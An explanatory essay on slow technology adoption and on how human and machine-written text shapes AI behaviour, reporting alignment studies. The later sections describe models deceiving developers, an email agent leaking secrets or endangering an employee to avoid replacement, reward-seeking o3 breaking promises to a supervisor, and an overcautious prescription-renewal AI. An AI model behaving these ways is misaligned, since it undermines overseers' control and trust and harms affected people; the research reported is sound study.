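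*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Suppose an item costs $10 to make in a steam factory and $7 in an electric one, and a new building of either kind adds $4 per item. The owner of an existing steam factory spends $10 per item by keeping it and $11 by replacing it with an electric one. A firm that needs a new building anyway would spend $14 per item with steam and $11 with electricity, so it chooses electricity. David found that expanding industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, were among the first to benefit.

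Electricity became cheaper after about 1914, and firms built many new factories in the 1920s. For three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year, and it widened in 13 of 14 major industry groups. War and new laws had also ended mass immigration from Europe, and real wages were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labour market both contributed to the faster growth and reinforced each other.

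Habit probably played a smaller part in this delay than the buildings did. David mentions that architects and engineers had to learn how to design electric factories, but they could only learn by building some.

### Why AT&T kept its operators

In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. The local operator was reportedly a competitor's wife who had been redirecting Strowger's calls. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

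Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records and census data to find out why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. One reason was that the machines weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor improved the service, and automatic switches took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy.

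The other obstacle was that almost everything else in the business had developed around operators. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers, so callers could dial the first three letters of the name. The company also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented doing the operator's job. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

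Feigenbaum and Gross model this with activities that each combine a task of their own, such as billing, with the shared task of switching. An activity costs 1 unit, minus α/2 for each of its two tasks that the firm automates, minus β if both tasks use the same method and so fit together. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the costs before paying for equipment are:

- nothing automated: 1 − 0.2 = 0.80
- only switching automated: 1 − 0.15 = 0.85
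- both automated: 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.50

Automating only the switching makes the firm worse off, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. The firm gains by automating everything, but then it has to pay for every conversion at once.

AT&T changed course in 1917 and began to recommend automatic switching for large cities, because growth made manual switching unmanageable. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to require 70% to 80% fewer operators in these cities. By the 1920s operators made up over half of the company's workforce, and one writer predicted in 1930 that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

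In smaller cities, the switch to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half. Telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and the operators who stayed were older on average. These changes show that automation came with a wider reorganisation, but not how much the need to reorganise had delayed automation. Feigenbaum and Gross rely on AT&T's own records to assess that delay.

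Their explanation for the last sixty years is mostly economic. A small exchange had few possible connections, so its operators were cheap to keep. Dial telephones rose from 32% of AT&T's total in 1930 to 60% in 1940. By then, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller places. Britain made the same change between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991. Both had state-owned telephone services, so AT&T's position as a private regulated monopoly can't be the main cause.

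### Radiologists after ten years

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals have since hired more radiologists. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that period, so their real pay rose by about a tenth.

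Professional resistance is only part of the reason that hiring of radiologists is strong today. Radiologists spend much of their time on other work besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and talking to patients. Doctors also order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper to read. Many AI systems do worse at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training images. Rules also protect the job. Regulators have cleared most of these systems only to assist a clinician, and malpractice insurers are wary of a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. If a regulator allowed AI to report routine scans without a clinician, some of the demand for radiologists could disappear.

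### Utah's exceptions to medical licensing

Utah has started to make such exceptions for prescriptions. Its Office of AI Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 and upload photos of their face. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments the company has approved in advance, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

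ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the supervision loosens. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample. (Accounts differ on whether the 500 includes the first 100.)

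The first stage is too small to reliably catch rare mistakes. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, reviewers who recognised every mistake they saw would still have a 37% chance of finding none in the first 100 prescriptions. That chance would fall below 1% after 500 prescriptions.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how a profession can respond. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026 and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after it was running. The state kept the pilot going, but in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials promised to involve the board more closely. The two sides later set up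 a joint working group.

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those cases agreed 91% of the time. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious in 31% of those cases. The company can adjust the system to approve more renewals.

These exceptions have limits. Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law, and ASCO AI in Oncology quotes a law professor who asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. In a similar agreement with another company, the Utah Department of Commerce preserved patients' right to sue.

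The pilots could weaken the licence to prescribe and still preserve doctors' prescribing habits. Nolla's main evidence of quality is that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. An AI that passes this test prescribes much as doctors already do, including any mistakes they tend to make. To find out whether the AI does better than doctors, Nolla would have to measure whether patients' skin clears up.

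### Wide use and shallow change

Many people now use AI at work but have changed little about how they work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports weekly use of 28%, from another study that Gallup helped run. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how they collaborated.

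Firms' profits show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as before. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and the share of companies reporting an effect doesn't measure its size. Still, companies seem to be adding AI to existing operations, as factories once attached electric motors to old shafts, more than they are reorganizing around it.

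*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) offers a theory of why hospitals might remain at partial adoption. Its main example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can reject the tool, use it only to save time on notes, or reorganise the working day around it and see more patients. The last option is hard to do alone, because the booking system and the other staff still follow the old timetable. The hospital as a whole gains only when enough doctors reorganise.

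Suppose partial use of a tool brings a doctor a benefit of 3 and takes effort worth 1, for a net gain of 2. Reorganising work around the tool brings a benefit of 2 and takes effort worth 5, but it brings a further 8 once enough colleagues have done the same. A doctor who reorganises alone is 3 worse off than with no tool, so everyone prefers partial use, even though each would gain 5 if everyone reorganised. If the further benefit requires the equivalent of 60% of the hospital's doctors to reorganise, and a partial user counts as a fifth of a full one, at least half must reorganise before it arrives.

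Distrust makes this worse. If doctors expect managers to use any saved time to cut staff or add patients, the promised 8 looks more like 2, and reorganising isn't worthwhile even if everyone does it. Social pressure can also discourage a doctor from working differently from colleagues. Ercole therefore recommends that the hospital commit by contract to how it will share the gains before the tool is introduced, and that it convert whole teams at once. A failed attempt can still make the next one easier, if enough doctors reorganised for long enough to get used to the new system.

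Ercole hasn't estimated from real hospitals how many doctors must change or how quickly the cost of changing falls. The model also assumes that partial users get none of the wider benefit, although a shorter queue might help everyone. Its claim that the most valuable technologies are the hardest to adopt follows partly from how it defines them. But it does explain, as the AT&T model doesn't, how a hospital can report high adoption for years while benefiting little from the technology. Doctors gain from partial use, whereas AT&T's managers had no reason to automate switching by itself, so they waited.

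### How long friction might slow AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that people and institutions adapt more slowly still. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. David's factories are one of their main precedents.

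Others think AI will get around the obstacles. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company like a new employee, read its documents and messages, and start work without any redesign. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) goes further, describing a company of AI workers that could copy its best engineer thousands of times, including the engineer's unwritten know-how. Such a company could take an old firm's customers instead of having to persuade the firm to change.

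Competition from automated newcomers can change a market faster than old-style firms convert. If 5% of the remaining old-style firms convert each year, half will have converted after about 14 years. If automated newcomers start with 1% of the market and double their share every year, they will pass half in under six years, although they can't keep doubling forever.

AT&T's experience suggests that newcomers cannot avoid every delay. Much of what AT&T had to change was outside the company, including callers' habits and regulators' approval, and an automated firm would face those too. Nolla has no receptionists or waiting rooms to reorganise, but it still needed a state waiver and supervising physicians. It can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments.

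The historical cases could also lead us to overestimate how long the change will take, because people had to redesign the work themselves and AI can do some of the redesigning. It could rewrite a billing system or draft a new timetable in days, though it couldn't put up a building or win a patient's trust that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "decades" therefore seems plausible for hospitals and courts, but too long for translation, software or bookkeeping, which a newcomer can usually sell without a licence.

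Competition does least to bring AI into government, because nobody can set up a rival tax office. Existing institutions have to adopt AI themselves, and their leaders decide which staff it replaces.

### When software replaces officials

Laws can't cover every case, so the officials who apply them have to use judgement. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argued that the decisions of teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect become the policy that the public experiences. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers had taken over many such decisions in the Netherlands, including those on student grants and traffic fines. Discretion had passed from the officials who met the public to the people who designed the systems.

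An official can also quietly refuse to apply a rule. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital offence, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief's life. This mercy saved many people, but it may also have helped a cruel law survive, since Parliament might have acted sooner if every such thief had hanged.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. From 2015 the government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual tax records. Officials had previously investigated discrepancies before demanding money. The new system instead spread a year's income evenly across its 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.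 The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Some staff saw the mistake and complained, but the process no longer included a step where they could stop it.

An AI official could do better than Robodebt's simple formula, since it could notice that a person had lost their job. Developers can also train a model to refuse unlawful orders. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If each of 50 officials independently has a 5% chance of refusing an improper order or leaking it to a journalist, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If 50 copies of one model receive the same order, the chance may be little more than 5%.

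People kept on as a safeguard for automated work may lose the skill to do that work themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which these doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

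Old prejudices can survive the officials who held them. Around 1980 Geoffrey Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants, and adjusted it until it agreed with the human selectors 90% to 95% of the time. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The program may have denied interviews to up to 60 applicants a year. It had reproduced this bias from the selectors' past decisions, and its high rate of agreement with them had made it look reliable.

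The program did make the prejudice easier to prove. A selector might never admit to marking down a foreign name, but investigators could see that the program took off as much as 15 points for one. A modern neural network trained on the same decisions would have no line of code that deducted points for a name, so investigators would have to send it pairs of applications identical except for the name and compare the scores.

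## How human text shapes an AI system's behaviour

While the St George's program reproduced the past decisions of one medical school's selectors, a language model reproduces patterns from the writing of many millions of people, most of whom never intended their writing to train a machine. Which of their views and habits reach the finished system depends on which pages developers collect and discard, and on the training they do afterwards.

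### Which pages get in

The largest AI companies keep their training text secret. The best public records are for Olmo, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. *OLMo* (2024) describes how the institute prepared the text for the first version. Its staff filtered pages by language, quality and content, deleted duplicates, mixed in other sources, and split everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied about 2.18 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as computer code.

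The next version used a stricter filter. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its web pages were the top-scoring 10% of a collection that had already passed simpler checks, and the institute added academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia. A small classifier, trained to give high scores to pages that resemble popular explanations on a Reddit forum or answers to instructions, many of which GPT-4 had written, scored the pages. An honest but rambling diary would probably score badly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that, for a later stage of training, the institute also tried a classifier trained on over 400,000 web pages rated by Meta's Llama 3. Language models therefore already influence which human writing their successors learn from.

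### Why common views become likely outputs

During pretraining, a computer adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

The sum runs over every word (strictly, every token) in the training text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability close to 0 adds a lot.

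Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "Keeping hens in cages is". Eighty continue with "cruel" and 20 with "normal", and nothing earlier on the page helps to predict which. If the model gives "cruel" a probability of 50% and the rest to "normal", its total loss on these words is about 69, using natural logarithms. At 95% the loss is about 64, and at 80% it is about 50, the lowest possible. The model minimises its loss by matching each word's share of these sentences, whether or not the majority is right.

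An assistant built on this model can exaggerate the majority further. Developers often make outputs less random by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. Squaring turns an 80–20 split into 94–6, and always choosing the most likely word produces "cruel" every time. Filters can have a similar effect. If a filter keeps 10% of the pages that say "cruel" but only 5% of those that say "normal", the share that say "cruel" rises from 80% to 89%.

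The model can still produce the minority view, because the probability of each word depends on the words before it. After three paragraphs in the style of a poultry trade magazine, "normal" may well be the more likely word. The model learns what each kind of writer tends to say, as well as what writers say on average.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines this link between text and output in three families of open models. Only about 5% of the sampled pretraining documents had a political slant, and left-leaning ones were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the first set of post-training examples for Olmo 3, the ratio was more than six to one. The researchers then had the models respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice services. Across eight issues, such as migration and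 welfare, the balance of opinion in the data correlated at 0.88 with the balance in the models' answers. Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training.

This is what we would expect from the loss formula. But the three collections of text take similar positions on these issues, so the study can't show how a model would answer if its text had leaned the other way.

### What people don't write down

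A model trained to predict text can learn only what the text contains or implies. People leave out much of what they know how to do, and they seldom explain what everyone around them takes for granted. A model trained on every surviving record of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, would still have missed an impurity that the material depended on, because the makers hadn't known about it.

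People who publish little have little influence, however many of them there are. An evenly divided public could produce the 80–20 split over cages if the people who object to cages write about them four times as often as everyone else. The same problem affects whole languages and cultures.

Text also records people's stated values more fully than their behaviour. About 70% of American hens were still in cages in 2021, but few of the shoppers who bought their eggs had written in praise of cages. A model could therefore learn a stronger objection to cages than most buyers acted on. This gives text an advantage over habit as a way to carry a value through a transition.

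### Many characters, one assistant

A model that has learned what different writers say can imitate many of them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base a theory of AI assistants on this fact. They work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

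The theory explains some otherwise odd results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. A programmer who secretly plants flaws is probably malicious, so the training made the models more likely to play a malicious character. The wider effect disappeared when the user in the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, although the code was much the same. Another team found the internal pattern in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

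AI systems also learn characters from fiction about AI. Anthropic's staff once began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this particular goal.

They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. On one view, the underlying model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and merely plays the character. They also describe an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. When the model continued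 the user's message, it wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In variations on this test, the pretrained model behind it usually gave both results about the same probability, so post-training had evidently changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

A further weakness is that the theory is hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried to portray a competent character and failed. That may be true, but it lets defenders of the theory count human-like behaviour as support and explain away much of the behaviour that isn't human-like.

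Marks and colleagues don't know whether the theory will hold for later models. Neural networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a human character behind it. More post-training gives such behaviour more opportunity to develop. The researchers hadn't noticed the theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful.

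### How much survives later training

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether writing about AI changes how AI behaves. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed pages that discussed AI or sinister machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

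The researchers then presented thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving developers. They had written the added documents to match some of the scenarios but not others. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios that matched the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
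| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing human writing about AI from the training data reduced harmful choices by a little under a third in scenarios covered by the study's example documents, and by almost half in other scenarios. Adding documents that showed AI behaving well reduced harmful choices much further, even in scenarios those documents didn't cover. Documents that showed AI behaving badly had only a modest effect, and only in the scenarios they covered.

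All four models then went through identical post-training. When Tice and colleagues also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. That is a large difference to remain after post-training. But bad text doesn't reliably produce a bad assistant. The model trained on the bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once the model represents it clearly.

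Good examples also worked nearly as well when they came late. After post-training, a model that had received them throughout its earlier training made harmful choices about 13% of the time, compared with about 15% for a model that had received them only in the last 1% of that training. But all these results come from small models making simple two-way choices, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily.

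What a model learns before fine-tuning can also determine what it takes from the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) in which the model learned from documents about its spec. They wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordability, and the other to valuing American things. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

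Li and colleagues also tested a more dangerous scenario, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on documents about a suitable spec, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. But when they increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, the second model eventually did about as well without the documents. Earlier text seems to matter most where later training is brief or ambiguous.

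Language models wrote the added documents in both experiments, so neither cleanly tests the effect of human writing. The best evidence about ordinary human text comes from Tice and colleagues, who removed it from one model's training data and found a real but smaller effect.

### What success teaches

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes high-scoring attempts more probable, works differently from prediction. The grader is often a program, and an attempt can score well even if no person has written anything like it.

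The process can also spread traits that the grader never looks at. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the output, it reduces to:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. Suppose 20% of outputs flatter the user, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other outputs by 0.95. The share of flattering outputs rises to 24%. The step may have favoured them only because they happened to be correct more often.

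They tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that someone had suggested, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

The equation also shows that reinforcement learning can't spread a trait that never appears in the model's outputs, because the covariance is then zero. Pretraining gives almost any behaviour some tiny probability, and growth can be quick once it starts. If each step raises the odds of a trait by 10%, a trait that begins in one output in a thousand reaches half of all outputs after 73 steps, and one that begins in one in a million does so after 145. But a grader can't reward the rarer trait until it appears in an attempt. Reinforcement learning can build new behaviour out of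 small steps, but human text strongly influences which steps the model tries first.

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. The two lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader valued finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and another copy on documents that said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

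An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that valued finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that valued honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Text still mattered, since the model learned from the documents what the grader wanted, but reinforcement learning had made the grader's wishes affect its behaviour much more. The training may have amplified a familiar motive rather than created a new one, because human writing includes many examples of students who study only for the exam.

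The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect.

The amount or variety of training could be one explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind gets practice in 1% of attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can get practice in all of them. The rarer this habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to outcompete the narrower tricks.

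This depends on the habit paying off and carrying over from one task to another, and *Physics of RL* cautions against taking the model's details too seriously. Variety should also favour useful general skills such as arithmetic. But in the model, earlier text has a lasting effect because the habit's starting frequency comes largely from pretraining. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from Geodesic, the group that ran the experiment on writing about AI, likewise describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting point shapes where reinforcement learning takes it. If large models behave this way, human text could keep influencing them even after reinforcement learning makes up most of their training.

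### Text that machines write

Models write a growing share of training text. After pretraining Olmo 3 on roughly 6 trillion tokens, the Allen Institute trained it on another 100 billion chosen to improve particular skills. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that good-quality web pages made up 22.5% of this second batch, and pages from a science-heavy crawl another 5%. The rest included step-by-step reasoning that models had written. Some companies had gone further by 2024. Microsoft took 40% of the pretraining mix for Phi-4 from model-written text and another 15% from web pages that models had reworded. Nvidia said that models had generated over 98% of the data it used to align Nemotron-4.

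Machine-written text derives from human text, but repeated copying can gradually remove minority views. Suppose each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, and developers square the probabilities each time, as in the cage example. The share of outputs that say "normal" falls from 20% to 6%, then to 0.4%. If half of each model's training text is fresh human writing instead, "normal" settles at about 11% of the text, so the view persists. Developers can also prompt models to write from neglected points of view. Copying can add traits too, including ones that no reader would notice in the text a model learns from.

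Human text is losing influence fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and generate endless new problems. Its influence is declining more slowly on questions that software can't score, such as what duties people have to hens, where a model has little to learn from except what people wrote and what other models wrote based on it. People also write the specifications and many of the instructions that guide graders, and the model learned what those words mean from human text.

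The clearer change is in whose text shapes the model. When a model is pretrained on unfiltered text, everyone who publishes has some influence on it. But in a test by Tice and colleagues, about 7.5 million machine-written documents, 1% of the training text, outweighed the effect of everything people had written about AI. An advocate who wants future models to take hens' welfare seriously may therefore achieve more by persuading one developer to add such documents than by publishing another hundred essays, though the developer could just as easily leave them out of the next model's training text.

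## Whose culture the text carries, and how it returns to people

If a language model learns its attitudes from published text, they should resemble those of the people who publish most. Researchers test this by giving models opinion surveys designed for people. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, politics, family and trust since 1981.

### Models on a map of values

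Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place twelve models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map is based on ten survey questions, on topics such as the importance of God, national pride, abortion and whether most people can be trusted. A statistical method reduces each country's average answers to two numbers. The first is higher where people put tolerance and participation ("self-expression") ahead of economic and physical security ("survival"), and the second is higher where people are more secular and less traditional. The same calculation converts a model's answers into a position on the map.

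| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map of cultural values, and all ten, including four from China, landed in the self-expression half. This fits an earlier study, recounted in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that five GPT models gave answers most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT versions closer to that country's answers in 71% to 81% of cases, but didn't fully remove the Western default.

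A developer's location seems to matter less than one might expect. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, GPT-4o was much closer to Yi-6B than to Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably because developers everywhere train on much the same web pages and often on the output of one another's models. Uzwyshyn describes a similar result from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which put open-ended questions to 70 models from three continents. Most of them compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. But most of the models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map were small or old by 2026 standards, so it is weaker evidence about today's best systems.

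### What a questionnaire misses

Small changes in wording can move a model a long way. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the instructions friendlier or more combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. One of the Qwen models hardly moved. To see how much this matters, they calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

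The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so models often can't be reliably distinguished by a single answer. But the ratio also rises when models agree, because the denominator shrinks. Some of these high ratios may therefore reflect a shared outlook rather than random answers. The general Western tilt is much better established than any model's exact position.

A model's answers also depend on the language of the prompt. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT gave more weight to relationships and context when prompted in Chinese than in English. An earlier study in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models matched a country's survey answers better in its dominant language. But differences between a model's answers in two languages don't necessarily reflect differences between the people who speak them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist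 in Practice* (2026) asked models in four languages how they would vote on real Swiss referendum proposals. GPT-5.4 answered almost identically in all four, while Mistral and Llama varied a lot. Switzerland's French- and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the gaps between the models' French and German answers showed no significant relationship to the gaps between the cantons' votes.

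The referendum test also showed that Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than ideology. Questions about general values would probably miss this. But even a vote on a specific proposal is only a statement, and it doesn't show how an AI agent would act, such as which eggs it would buy for a restaurant.

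A model's default answers also don't show everything it has learned. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how models represent countries internally with how people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. Across 43 countries, the two correlated at 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model and method, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. Models seem to learn a fair amount about many cultures, even though their answers reflect only a few of them unless a user asks otherwise.

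### Models that stop in 1930

Modern models share so much of their training that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text. A cleaner test is to train a model only on writing from before a certain date. Asking a modern model to imitate writing from that period doesn't work as well. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose didn't make it write in the period's style. Further training on period text produced output that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

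The best-known of these models is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. Other teams chose earlier dates or other languages. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. It also describes Ranke-4B, a Zurich project with models trained on text up to various dates between 1913 and 1946.

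Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026) asked Talkie and GPT-5.5 twelve moral questions, and the two models took opposite sides on ten. Talkie typically answered that the death penalty for murder was justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, that hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable because it prevented worse behaviour, and that marriages between people of different races failed because racial differences worked against harmony. Its answers about euthanasia and hitting children fell on both sides, so it had also learned some of the period's disagreements.

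The result of ten out of twelve overstates the general difference, because the researchers looked for contested questions and drew some of them from topics on which American opinion had changed a lot. GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in size and post-training. Putting the same questions to Talkie's modern twin would separate the effect of the training text from the effects of size and post-training.

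It is also unclear whether Talkie's answers reflect public opinion in 1930. Its usual answer matched the majority in the earliest available poll on five of eight questions, and coin flips would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls are an inexact test because they date from 1936 or later.

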